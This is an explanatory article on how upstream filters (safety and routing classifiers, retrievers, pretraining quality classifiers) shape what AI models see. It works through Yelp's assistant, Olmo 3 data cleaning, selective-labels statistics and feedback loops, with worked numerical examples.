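# Upstream filters in AI systems: how classifiers and retrievers decide what a model sees

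## What upstream filters are and where they sit

An upstream filter is a part of an AI system that decides which items reach another, usually larger, model. The items can be web pages considered for a training set, questions that people type into a chatbot, passages in a document collection, or candidate questions for a test. Most filters are small models. A classifier sorts items into categories, a router picks which of several models will answer a request, and a retriever searches a collection and returns a few passages. The model that receives the filter's output is the *main model*. It works with the *passed data*, the items the filter let through, and usually cannot determine what the *removed data* contained.

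Engineers call a product that combines several models and tools a *compound AI system*. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term to a post by Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. They write such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of large language models (LLMs, the text-producing models behind chatbots), C is the set of other components, and D is the design that connects them. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses a looser definition, any system that tackles a task with several interacting components, and treats "language model pipeline" and "multi-agent system" as near-synonyms. In the f(L, C, D) notation, filters belong to C, and D determines where they sit. Two products that run the same language model can give different answers because their designs give it different material.

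### A question to Yelp's assistant

Yelp, a website where customers review local businesses, runs an assistant on its business pages that answers questions such as "Is the patio heated?" Yelp (2026) described the system on its engineering blog in March. In the prototype, the large model that wrote the answer received everything Yelp had on the business, including menus, opening hours and amenities. In the production version, four small models run before the large one.

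When a question comes in, the system adds any recent chat history and sends the result to all four at once. Two of them determine whether the assistant should answer. The Trust & Safety classifier looks for attempts to override the assistant's instructions, requests connected with illegal acts, and other questions that Yelp wants to avoid. If it flags the question, the system cancels the remaining work and sends a prewritten reply. The Inquiry Type classifier checks whether a single business page could answer the question. Someone who types "Show me good plumbers" gets a pointer to Yelp's ordinary search, and someone who wants to change a password gets a link to the support page. Yelp built both classifiers by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. It used a few thousand labelled questions for Trust & Safety, about half of them legitimate, and about 7,000 for Inquiry Type.

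The other two models control what the main model will read. A source selector picks among sources such as reviews, photos, the menu and the business's website. A keyword generator turns the question into search terms that depend on the business. For "Do they have vegan options?", the terms include "cruelty-free" and "vegan shampoo" at a hair salon, and "bean burrito" and "nopales" at a Mexican restaurant. A search engine then fetches matching text, another step extracts the snippets around the keywords, and the main model writes a short answer with citations. If a question is too broad for keywords, such as "What should I know about this place?", the generator returns nothing and the system filters by recency instead, fetching recent reviews and photos.

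Yelp Assistant typically takes about 1.4 seconds to analyze a question and decide whether to fetch anything and what to fetch, but only about 0.03 seconds to retrieve it. These figures come from *How Yelp Built “Yelp Assistant”*, an article that the software newsletter ByteByteGo wrote with Yelp's help.

Suppose the only evidence of a heated patio is a review that mentions "big lamps outside in winter", and the keyword list includes "heater" and "heated" but not "lamps". The search misses that review, so the main model reads the other snippets, finds no mention of heating, and tells the user there is none. The answer is wrong, even though it is faithful to everything the model read. A better main model wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't receive the review either. Yelp acknowledges a similar weakness in its own keyword search, which finds less of the relevant material when questions are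 unspecific. The company is working on search by meaning as a complement.

Cost is a major reason to filter, since every word in the prompt adds expense and delay. Yelp reports that sending only the content it judged necessary cut the cost of a question to 25% of the original. Another reason is relevance, because Yelp's prototype was more likely to miss the right answer when irrelevant text surrounded it. The classifier at the front is there for safety, and Yelp had not needed it while only its own staff were asking questions.

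These savings can come with lower quality. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) tested a question-answering system in which a small classifier estimated how hard each question was and sent it to either a cheap local model or a paid one. The best routed version cost 27% less than sending everything to the paid model, but scored 6.1 points lower on F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the correct one. The paper's summary overstates this result by describing it as reaching the baseline.

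### The four places for a filter

A filter can select the data a model trains on, the inputs that reach a deployed model, the documents the model receives from a collection, or the examples that go into a test set or score. Yelp's Trust & Safety and Inquiry Type classifiers filter inputs to a deployed model, while its source selector and keyword search select what the model receives from a collection.

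The largest filters by volume work before training. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a first stage in which it learns to predict large amounts of text, and developers choose that text with simple rules and classifiers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a process that started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Rules and a language classifier reduced them to 38.7 billion, removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and the final training mix used 3.15 billion, or about 1.2% of the original number. The cut is less drastic than it looks, since about 29 billion of the discarded documents were copies or near-copies of others. Rules did most of the cutting. Those about length alone removed 103.4 billion documents, while the classifier that checks for English removed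 6.2 billion. Classifiers for topic and quality were used later, in the step from 9.7 billion to 3.15 billion.

Filters placed before a deployed model act on requests. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, has safety classifiers that look for risky biology questions. When one fires, the system re-routes the request to a *fallback*, another model with less biological capability. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that an update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. For two sibling models, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists web search results, files and stored memory among the material that the classifiers check, so text the user never typed can also trigger a fallback.

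A retriever sits between a collection of documents and the model, and selects which text the model sees. Yelp's retriever searches mostly by keyword, but the more common textbook design, which Chen and colleagues describe, searches by similarity of meaning. The developer splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system converts the question in the same way and passes on the *k* chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. Retrieval is a strict form of filtering, since a retriever that returns ten chunks from a collection of a million excludes 99.999% of them.

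Test sets go through filters too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions that people find easy. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They expanded these into families of similar questions, dropped families whose starting question too few human raters had solved, and then audited the rest for ambiguity and wrong answers. Of 315 complete families, 136 remained. Because the test was built from questions that models had already gotten wrong, a model's failure rate on it is not an estimate of its failure rate on easy questions in general.

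### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers give each item a number, called a *score*, and the developer sets a *threshold* that separates the items the filter passes from those it removes. The Olmo 3 team used a threshold of 0.65 on its classifier's score for English, so a page scoring 0.66 passed and one scoring 0.64 was removed. The share of items that pass is the *pass rate*. When it differs between groups of items, the passed data has a different make-up from the original data, a difference called a *selection effect*.

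Filters also make mistakes. For a safety filter, a *false positive* is a harmless item that it removes, and a *false negative* is a harmful item that it passes. The filter's *precision* is the share of removed items that are harmful, and its *recall* is the share of harmful items that it removes.

Real numbers help here. *Olmo 3* reports on a classifier that sorts web pages into 24 topics, and for the topic "Adult Content" its precision was 0.894 and its recall 0.575. The team used it for sorting, but imagine a filter that removed every page with that label from a batch of 10,000, of which 1,000 really are adult content:

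| | Removed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 575 | 425 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 68 (false positives) | 8,932 | 9,000 |
| Total | 643 | 9,357 | 10,000 |

Precision is 575 out of 643, and recall is 575 out of 1,000. The overall pass rate is about 94%, but it is 42.5% for adult pages and 99.2% for the others. Someone who inspected only the removed pages would think well of this filter, because nearly nine in ten of them are adult pages. The 425 adult pages it missed are mixed in with almost 9,000 harmless pages that it also passed.

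Precision also depends on how common the harmful items are, which developers can easily forget when they move a filter from a test sample to real traffic. If only 100 of the 10,000 pages were adult content, the same classifier with the same error rates would catch 57 or 58 of them and still remove about 75 harmless pages. Its precision would drop from 89% to about 43%.

A stricter threshold makes a filter miss fewer harmful items but remove more harmless ones. Anthropic openly accepted this tradeoff with Fable 5, blocking a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Reducing both kinds of error takes a classifier that better separates harmful items from harmless ones, and for the August update Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it.

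For a retriever, precision and recall describe the items that pass. Precision is the share of fetched passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the retriever fetched. While tuning their keyword generator, Yelp's engineers got low precision from vague keywords, which matched everything, and low recall from narrow ones, which matched nothing.

### Why the effects stay hidden

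Counting a filter's false negatives and false positives requires both the items it kept and the items it removed, and often only one set survives. *SoK* (2026) examined public datasets for classifying encrypted network traffic, which means identifying what a connection is for without reading its contents. These datasets mainly contain the samples and their final labels, and do not necessarily preserve a record of the selection. Other researchers can train on them and reproduce the published scores, but may be unable to establish which connections the builders left out. This problem is not specific to network traffic. The Olmo 3 report is more informative because it gives the number of documents that each cleaning rule removed, though these counts don't show what the documents contained.

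Responsibility is also divided. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each party in an AI supply chain typically sees only the components it manages. One firm may supply the language model, another host it, and a third add the safety filter and the document collection. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) describes a similar division in science, where astronomers work with a classifier's scores for galaxies, stars and quasars. Large collaborations develop such classifiers over many years and may train them on raw data that the astronomers cannot access.

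In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) describe a tool that searches public documents for every model and dataset that shaped a given language model release. They applied it to four releases and found that between 75% and 82% of the confirmed dependencies lay outside the developer's own organisation. These figures cover training data and evaluations as well as filters, but one of their cases involves a filter specifically. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, learned partly from a collection of mathematical web pages chosen by a classifier. The classifier's makers had trained it on ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta. Llama's ratings thus helped determine what SmolLM3 learned from, but SmolLM3's documentation does not name Llama as a source. The developers themselves had not known about some of the dependencies the tool found.

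Yelp uses other language models to grade its assistant's answers every day from logs of question-answering calls. A question that the Trust & Safety classifier rejects seems never to produce such a call, so wrongly rejecting a harmless question probably wouldn't affect the daily grades. Yelp also searches its logs for new kinds of question, which may catch some of these mistakes. Its check on retrieval looks stronger because, by Yelp's account, the correctness grader receives all the available content on the business and could detect that an overlooked review contradicts the answer. But ByteByteGo describes the grader as comparing the answer with the retrieved snippets, and a grader built that way would miss the lamps on the patio just as the main model did.

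Totals at the end of a chain can mislead in a similar way. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found no significant gender gap between the people who registered with Barcelona's public employment agency and those who got jobs, but it found five disparities at steps in between. Filters can also distort comparisons between models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) applied different filters to the same hospital records and found that the choice of filter changed how hard the prediction task was. Filters that dropped whole records most affected patients whom staff had monitored only occasionally, and predictions of death got worse. Filters can also make a task easier, and the same filter helped on one task and hurt on another. Two teams that start from one dataset and clean it differently may therefore report different scores for equally good models.

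## How a filter changes the data behind it

The size of a selection effect follows from a short formula. Write p(x) for the share of the original data that consists of items of kind x, and s(x) for the probability that the filter passes an item of that kind. If someone draws an item at random from the original data, the chance that it is of kind x and also passes is p(x)s(x). Adding this up over every kind of item gives the overall pass rate, E[s], the average of s(x) over the original data. The main model receives only the items that passed, so the share of kind x in its data is

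p(x)s(x) / E[s]

and not p(x). A kind of item becomes more common if its pass rate is above average and rarer if its pass rate is below. In the earlier example of adult content, adult pages were 10% of the batch and had a pass rate of 42.5%, against 93.6% overall. Their share of the passed pages is therefore 10% × 42.5/93.6, or about 4.5%.

Most classifiers always give the same page the same score, so s(x) is either 1 or 0 for a single page. It can be a fraction when x stands for a group of pages and only some of them pass.

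If s(x) is the same for every item, the main model gets less data but in the same proportions. An uneven filter isn't necessarily harmful either, since filters are meant to be selective. The Olmo 3 team, for example, removed copies and near-copies that few people would want to keep. The effect of a filter depends on how well the passed data matches what the main model will meet in use. Raw web pages match most uses poorly, and a filter can improve or worsen the match. It does harm when it thins out items the model will later have to handle, or facts it will need, and nothing else in the passed data makes up for the loss.

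Collecting more raw data doesn't correct the shares, because the formula doesn't include the dataset's size. It can restore the number of examples, which may be enough if the model needs only a few thousand of some kind. But if s(x) is zero for some kind of item, no amount of extra data will get an example of it through the filter.

### Several filters in a row

Suppose that 10% of items belong to group B and the rest to group A, and that a filter passes 95% of group A and 70% of group B. Its overall pass rate is 92.5%, which sounds lenient. Group B's share falls to 7 out of 92.5, or 7.6%. Three such filters in a row have this effect on 10,000 items:

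| | Group A | Group B | B's share | Pass rate of the latest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% | |
| After one filter | 8,550 | 700 | 7.6% | 92.5% |
| After two | 8,123 | 490 | 5.7% | 93.1% |
| After three | 7,716 | 343 | 4.3% | 93.6% |

Each filter passes more than 90% of the items that reach it, yet only about a third of group B's items remain at the end, and the group's share of the data falls to less than half of what it was. The overall pass rate rises along the chain because fewer B items are left to remove. An engineer who monitored only that rate would think the later filters were less strict.

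The original data has one B item for every nine A items, and each filter multiplies the ratio of B to A by 70/95, or about 0.74. After three filters, there is one B item for every 22 or 23 A items. To end up with the original 1,000 B items, the developer would need almost three times as much raw data, and would also get nearly 22,500 A items.

All this assumes that each filter passes 95% of the A items and 70% of the B items that reach it. Real filters overlap to some degree in what they flag. If all three flagged exactly the same items, the later two would remove nothing and B's share would stay at 7.6%. If each flagged a different 5% of the original A items and a different 30% of the original B items, only 100 B items would survive, making up 1.3% of the passed data, even though each filter would pass over 90% of what reached it. Measuring each filter separately on the original data therefore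 isn't enough to determine the effect of the whole chain. That requires tracking the same items through every filter. The intermediate steps also need checking because disparities can cancel out, as they did among the job seekers in Barcelona.

### Selection by features and selection by outcome

Many models predict an outcome, also called a label, from a set of features. A bank's model, for instance, might use income and credit history to predict whether a borrower will repay. The damage a filter does to such a model depends on what determines the filter's decisions.

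If a filter's decisions depend only on features that the developer has recorded, the items that pass are a random subset of those with identical features, so each outcome is as common among them as it was before filtering. The filter changes the mix of features but not the relationship between features and outcome, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) describes this as a very special case that is much easier to correct than selection in general. A developer who knows the pass rates can restore the original mix by weighting each passed item by the inverse of its pass rate, so group B items count 1/0.70 times and group A items 1/0.95 times. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) credits this correction to Zadrozny's 2004 work.

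Now suppose the filter's decisions also depend on how likely the model is to answer correctly. Let group B be 1,000 questions in Portuguese, of which the main model would answer 500 correctly if it received them all. The filter passes 700. If it passes easy and hard questions equally often, the model gets about 350 of the 700 right, and its measured accuracy is 50%, the true figure. But a filter that tends to drop garbled or unusual questions might pass 90% of the questions the model would get right and only 50% of the others. That filter also passes 700 questions, but the model gets 450 right and 250 wrong, so its measured accuracy is 64%.

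Reweighting by language does not help here because it leaves the mix of Portuguese questions unchanged. Giving each Portuguese question a weight of 1/0.70 makes the 700 questions count as 1,000, but 643 of these count as correct when the true number is 500.

The selection formula makes the difference clear. Among items with features x, the share that has outcome y after filtering is

p(y|x) · s(x, y) / s(x)

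where p(y|x) is the original share, s(x, y) is the pass rate for items with those features and that outcome, and s(x) is the pass rate for all items with those features. If the outcome makes no difference to the filter, s(x, y) equals s(x) and the two cancel. Otherwise, the correct weights have to depend on y, and y is exactly what nobody has recorded for the removed items. Statisticians say that such data are *missing not at random*. Their name for the easier case, *missing at random*, is confusing, because the items can be missing in a very regular way as long as the recorded features account for it.

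Whether a dataset falls under one heading or the other depends on what the developer recorded. If the dataset had a column for how garbled each question was, and garbling accounted for the entire link between passing and being answerable, weighting by language and garbling together would work. But no one can tell from the observed data whether such a column is missing. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, need to assume that none is missing for their method of estimating a model's error, and they acknowledge that this assumption isn't directly testable. When they created synthetic data in which a hidden variable influenced both the outcomes and which outcomes got recorded, all the methods they compared, including theirs, became more biased as the variable's influence grew.

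Human decision-makers are especially likely to create this problem. A judge may react to a defendant's manner in court, which the case file doesn't mention. For such decisions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results. A software classifier is less prone to this problem because its decision depends only on its input. A developer who keeps the classifier and all its inputs has, in principle, a record of every feature that affected its decisions.

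When a classifier uses a fixed threshold, some kinds of item never pass, and reweighting the items that do pass cannot make up for their absence. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes a similar point about human decisions. Correction methods usually assume that every case has some chance of selection, but the kinds of case that experts find easy to reject never appear in the labelled data. Very small chances of selection are also a problem, because a few items with enormous weights then determine the result. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) found that this could ruin a model even when the researchers used the true weights.

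Selection tied to the outcome can sometimes be dealt with. Labour economists faced this problem early, because surveys record a wage only for people who have a job. A woman takes a job if it pays more than the lowest wage she would accept, so the wages in a survey are not a random sample of what all women could earn. Suppose having children raises the lowest wage a woman would accept but has no effect on what employers offer. A regression fitted to working women can still show a link between children and wages, because children affect who is in the sample.

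*Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979) treated this as an omitted-variable problem and proposed a way to estimate the missing variable. The analyst starts with data on all women and estimates each one's probability of having a job. That probability determines a correction term, which is close to zero for women who are almost certain to work and grows as the probability falls. The analyst then adds the term to the wage regression. Heckman used the method to re-estimate an earlier model of women's labour supply.

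The correction usually assumes that the unmeasured influences on working and on wages follow a joint normal distribution. It also requires data on the features of women who don't work, because the probability of working can't be estimated from working women alone. For an AI system, the equivalent is a log of the items the filter removed, which is useful even if it doesn't record their outcomes.

### Accuracy on passed data

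In the Portuguese example, the filter made the main model look better than it was. A different filter could make it look worse, and nobody could tell which had happened from the passed questions alone. If two collections of 1,000 questions shared the same 900 passed questions, the model might answer all 100 removed questions correctly in one collection and none in the other. Any measurement on the passed questions would still give the same result for both. A conclusion about the removed questions therefore requires either an assumption about how similar they are to the passed ones or labels for some of them.

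A high pass rate limits how much a filter can distort a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a filter passes 900 of 1,000 questions and the model answers 90% of those correctly. Its accuracy on all 1,000 must be between 81% and 91%, though its accuracy on the 100 removed questions could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Medical researchers have known a version of this problem for decades as *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, cites work from 1983 on estimating the accuracy of diagnostic tests when only selected patients get a definitive test. Doctors tend to order the definitive test for patients who already look ill. If a screening model misses a sick patient who looks well, and no doctor orders the test, the model's accuracy statistics don't include the miss.

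Even the direction of the error can be hard to guess. Ulichney and Coston took real patient features from a database of over 200,000 admissions to intensive care units in the United States and simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true error of the model they were testing. In their simulation, older patients were at higher risk and less likely to have a recorded outcome. A method that ignored the missing outcomes overstated the model's error at every hospital they tested, though one might have expected it to understate the error. The overstatement grew as the recording became more selective.

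Ulichney and Coston's method corrects for both selective recording and differences between hospitals. In a simulation, it had the least bias at the hospitals whose patients differed from the training hospital's, but recording in that simulation depended only on features the method could use. They also applied it to real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test. Correcting for selective testing changed the estimated error, or the uncertainty around it, for some combinations of hospital and test and made little difference for others. No one could check these estimates, because the clinicians never ran the missing tests.

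### Retraining on passed data

Researchers use the term *selective labels* when outcomes become known only for items that passed a filter. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail decisions as an example. A court can find out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as circularity, since the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

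An AI filter produces selective labels too. If a safety classifier passes a harmful question, someone may notice the result, but if it blocks a harmless one, the main model gives no answer, so no rating or later incident can show the developer that the question was harmless. Retraining the classifier on passed questions can therefore correct its false negatives, but the new training data contain none of its false positives. The developer keeps getting direct evidence for tightening the filter but has to extrapolate to find evidence for loosening it, for example from a long run of harmless questions that only just passed.

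*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example of how badly this can go wrong. In lending terms, 90% of applicants are of a type coded −1 and 10% are of a type coded +1, and all applicants would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter, θ, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum B. An applicant's score is θ times the type code, and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least 0. When θ = 0, everyone scores 0 and gets a loan. This value also minimizes the model's training error over all applicants.

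But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, applicants of type −1 score below zero and the lender never sees them repay. It only gets data on repayments by type +1. A larger θ always fits those repayments better, so retraining pushes θ up to B. If B is 5, the model gives rejected applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 100%. Its predictions for accepted applicants are nearly perfect, and those are the only predictions the lender can check.

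The example is contrived because this model can't give both types a high score. A more flexible model could, though nothing in the accepted data would require it to. The example shows how large the error can get when the population doesn't change, but not how large it usually is.

The lending simulation in the same paper is more realistic. It used FICO credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining, and here the lender's decisions did affect applicants' later scores. The ideal solution was the one that full knowledge of repayments would have produced. A lender who retrained only on accepted applicants ended up further from it than one who used the correction that Valdrighi and colleagues propose. Reusing data from earlier rounds did almost no better than retraining on the latest accepted applicants, because the earlier data also left out rejected applicants.

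Valdrighi and colleagues' correction gives each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities, based on similar accepted applicants, and trains the model against the worst case in that range. The range's width depends on how much repayment can differ between similar applicants. Data on accepted applicants alone can't determine this, so in one test they estimated it from a few applicants accepted at random, a form of bypass sample.

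Differences in leniency between decision-makers can also supply some of the missing labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which starts from the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since the outcomes of their cases are known. The researcher uses a model to pick which of these defendants to jail, riskiest first, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and then compares failures to appear among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released. This works even if the judges noticed things that the data don't include, provided that the judges receive similar mixes of cases. It provides no information on defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail. If a product has only one version of its filter, the developer has no equivalent of the lenient judge's data unless the filter has at some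 point run with a looser threshold.

Retraining can also turn a small difference between groups into a total one. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime and then adds any crime they find there to the records. In their basic model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each one recorded in B. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes and is then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

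When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start, not on crime. When the rates differ even slightly, the officer's visits converge on the area with the higher rate. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, they converge on B with probability 1.

The selection formula accounts for this. An area's recorded crime is proportional to its true crime rate times its share of visits, just as the passed data are proportional to p(x)s(x). The records then set the next round of visits, so the filter is in effect applied again each round. If, as a simplification, each month's patrols follow only the previous month's records, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by a factor of 11/10 every month. From an even split, B gets 72% of patrols after ten months and 99% after fifty. The urn model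 changes more slowly because the old balls stay in it, but it approaches the same outcome.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with figures from Oakland, California, letting old balls gradually disappear. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and estimates of drug use implied true rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. At those rates, the busier area should get 56.7% of the police. When only crimes that police discovered went into the urn, that area's share converged to 100%. In this model, crimes reported by residents don't depend on where the police are, and including them with equal weight reduced the error without removing it. The researchers then simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial policing system, 300 times. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and didn't settle on the right share.

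A loop like this occurs only if the records influence later decisions. In an AI system, that can happen if a developer trains the next version of a filter to pass documents like those the current version passed. Training it instead on labels for a random sample of all documents, including removed ones, would avoid the loop.

For policing, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit an area. If 90% of visits go to A, the system drops 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With this fix, the urn converged to the correct shares, and PredPol's allocations fluctuated around them. Discarding records this way is equivalent to weighting each incident by the inverse of the visit rate, so it works only if officers visit every area at least occasionally. It also depends on officers finding crime at the rate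 at which it occurs, which Ensign and colleagues assumed throughout. They warn that their solution might not work otherwise. A filter with a fixed threshold doesn't meet the first requirement, because items below the threshold never get through and leave no records to reweight.

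## Quality classifiers that choose pretraining text

Simple rules can remove duplicates and broken pages from a web crawl, but many product listings, advertisements and pages of links remain. Developers therefore use a *quality classifier*, a model that gives each document a score, and train on the documents that score highest. The language models GPT-3, Llama and PaLM were all trained on web text selected this way. The developer usually defines quality by example, choosing a *reference set* of text that seems good and training the classifier to recognise similar documents. For the first Llama model, the reference set was Wikipedia.

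### From reference set to training set

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) studied the method on RedPajama-V2, a public web collection of 32 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They converted each document into a vector, as a retriever does with its chunks. They then drew equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the web, and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to tell the two groups apart. A document's score, s(x), is the model's estimated probability that the document came from the reference set. To keep the top fraction, k, of web documents, they estimated the score threshold from a sample and applied it to the whole collection. If k is 10%, the threshold is the score that 90% of web documents fall below.

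The negative examples in this procedure are a random sample of the web, not documents that anyone judged to be bad. The sample includes good pages, so the classifier learns what distinguishes the reference set from the average page.

### Why a high score is not the same as a close match

Write p_HQ(x) for the share of the reference set that consists of documents of kind x, and p_LQ(x) for their share of the web (HQ and LQ stand for high and low quality). Half of the classifier's training examples come from each source, so by Bayes' rule a perfect classifier would give a document the score

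s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Let r(x) be the ratio p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1)

This rises whenever r(x) rises, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio. Training on unequal numbers of examples would change the scores but not the order. A kind of document can therefore get a high score by being common in the reference set, by being rare on the web, or both. Here is an invented example with four kinds of document:

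| Kind of document | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked science answers | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.95 |
| How-to advice | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Chatty posts | 28% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| Advertisements | 2% | 34% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

How-to advice makes up half of the reference set, so a training set meant to imitate it should include plenty. But science answers score higher because they are so rare on the web. If the developer keeps the top 26% of the web, the training set contains both kinds in the same proportion as the web, with 25 pieces of how-to advice for every science answer. Keeping only the top 1% leaves nothing but science answers and excludes the kinds of text that make up the other four-fifths of the reference set.

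Real documents don't fall neatly into four kinds, and real classifiers make mistakes, so their scores only approximate the ratio. But the example suggests that a moderate filter could bring the training data closer to the reference set, while a strict one could move it further away.

### Higher test scores, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they trained models on text selected with varying strictness. The models were tiny by current standards, with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The reference sets included OpenOrca (3 million instructions with AI-written answers), KnowledgePile (a million documents collected for the knowledge they contain), and ARC-Easy (about 2,250 school science questions). ARC-Easy was also the main benchmark, or standard test.

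Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the selection tightened. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy dipped when k became too small, perhaps because the selected text was too specialised.

The researchers also measured each model's *loss* on the reference set, which is how badly the model predicted that text. If tighter filtering kept making the training data more like the reference set, this loss should have kept falling. It did so only when the reference set was ARC-Easy. For the others, it fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web data did.

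If a model reproduced the distribution of its training data perfectly, its loss on the reference set would be the sum of two parts:

H(D_HQ) + KL(D_HQ || D_CQF)

Here D_HQ is the reference set and D_CQF is the filtered data. H is the reference set's unpredictability, which doesn't depend on the filter. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the model reproduced the distribution of the filtered data perfectly, a rising loss would have to mean a growing distance between the two distributions. A model with 350 million parameters doesn't do that, so the rise is good evidence of growing distance but not proof.

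Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the paradox arises because the classifier in effect filters the reference set too. If a reference document's ratio is below the threshold, the filter removes similar documents from the training data, as happened to how-to advice in the example. To test this, they divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by score. As the filter tightened, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring group and sharply worse at predicting the bottom one. Averaged over all ten groups, the loss followed the same U-shaped curve as before.

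The researchers explain the rise in benchmark accuracy by arguing that reference documents resembling ordinary web text are probably the noisier ones, so a model loses little by not learning from similar web documents. The top-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile was also the closest to ARC-Easy in the vector space. Fine-tuning a larger model on that tenth improved its accuracy on ARC-Easy, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from all of KnowledgePile did not.

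The researchers tested whether the classifier's advantage came from imitating the reference set by trying CRISP, a method that imitates it more closely. CRISP groups web documents into clusters and samples them to match the reference set's proportions. With OpenOrca as the reference set, CRISP gave lower loss on OpenOrca but lower accuracy on the benchmark. Closer imitation helped when ARC-Easy was both the reference set and the test. A close match seems to help when the reference set accurately represents what the model will have to do, which OpenOrca and Wikipedia do only roughly.

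In a further experiment, the researchers wanted to compare filtered web text with an unlimited supply of reference text. Since no such supply exists, they used the top 20% of RedPajama-V2, as scored with OpenOrca, as a much larger reference set. They trained a second classifier to recognise it and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for a model trained directly on the larger reference set. But that reference set was loosely filtered web text, so the result mostly confirms that a strict filter beats a loose one. It doesn't establish that filtered web text would beat an equally large supply of carefully edited writing.

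The classifier can also pick up features unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than RedPajama's, and the classifier trained on them gave short documents higher scores. Restricting the lengths of the OpenOrca examples didn't remove this bias, but using shorter web pages as the negative examples did. The classifier trained on KnowledgePile did not have the same bias. Any difference between the two groups of training examples helps a classifier tell them apart, so even if a developer chooses a reference set for its content, the classifier can also favor documents with similar length, layout and tone.

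Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether a score measures quality. A model trained on the cleaner of two datasets should predict even the dirtier one better than a model trained on the dirtier one does. This can happen because training is imperfect and clean data are easier to learn from. The researchers made dirty data by scrambling the word order in a share of documents, and training on less scrambled data mostly did improve predictions on more scrambled data. The classifier's scores did not show this pattern when the researchers split web text into bands by score. By this test, the middle bands were better to train on than either the top 5% or the bottom 30%. The researchers recommend using these classifiers to remove bad text at scale and advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset.

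### Two definitions of quality

Two of the best-known public datasets of filtered web text, both released in 2024, use quite different classifiers. One is FineWeb-Edu, from the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a small model to predict those ratings, without using a reference set. It ran the small model over 15 trillion tokens of web text, rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. The score estimates the rating Llama would have given, so the ratio derived above doesn't apply to it directly, and a page doesn't score higher merely for being unusual.

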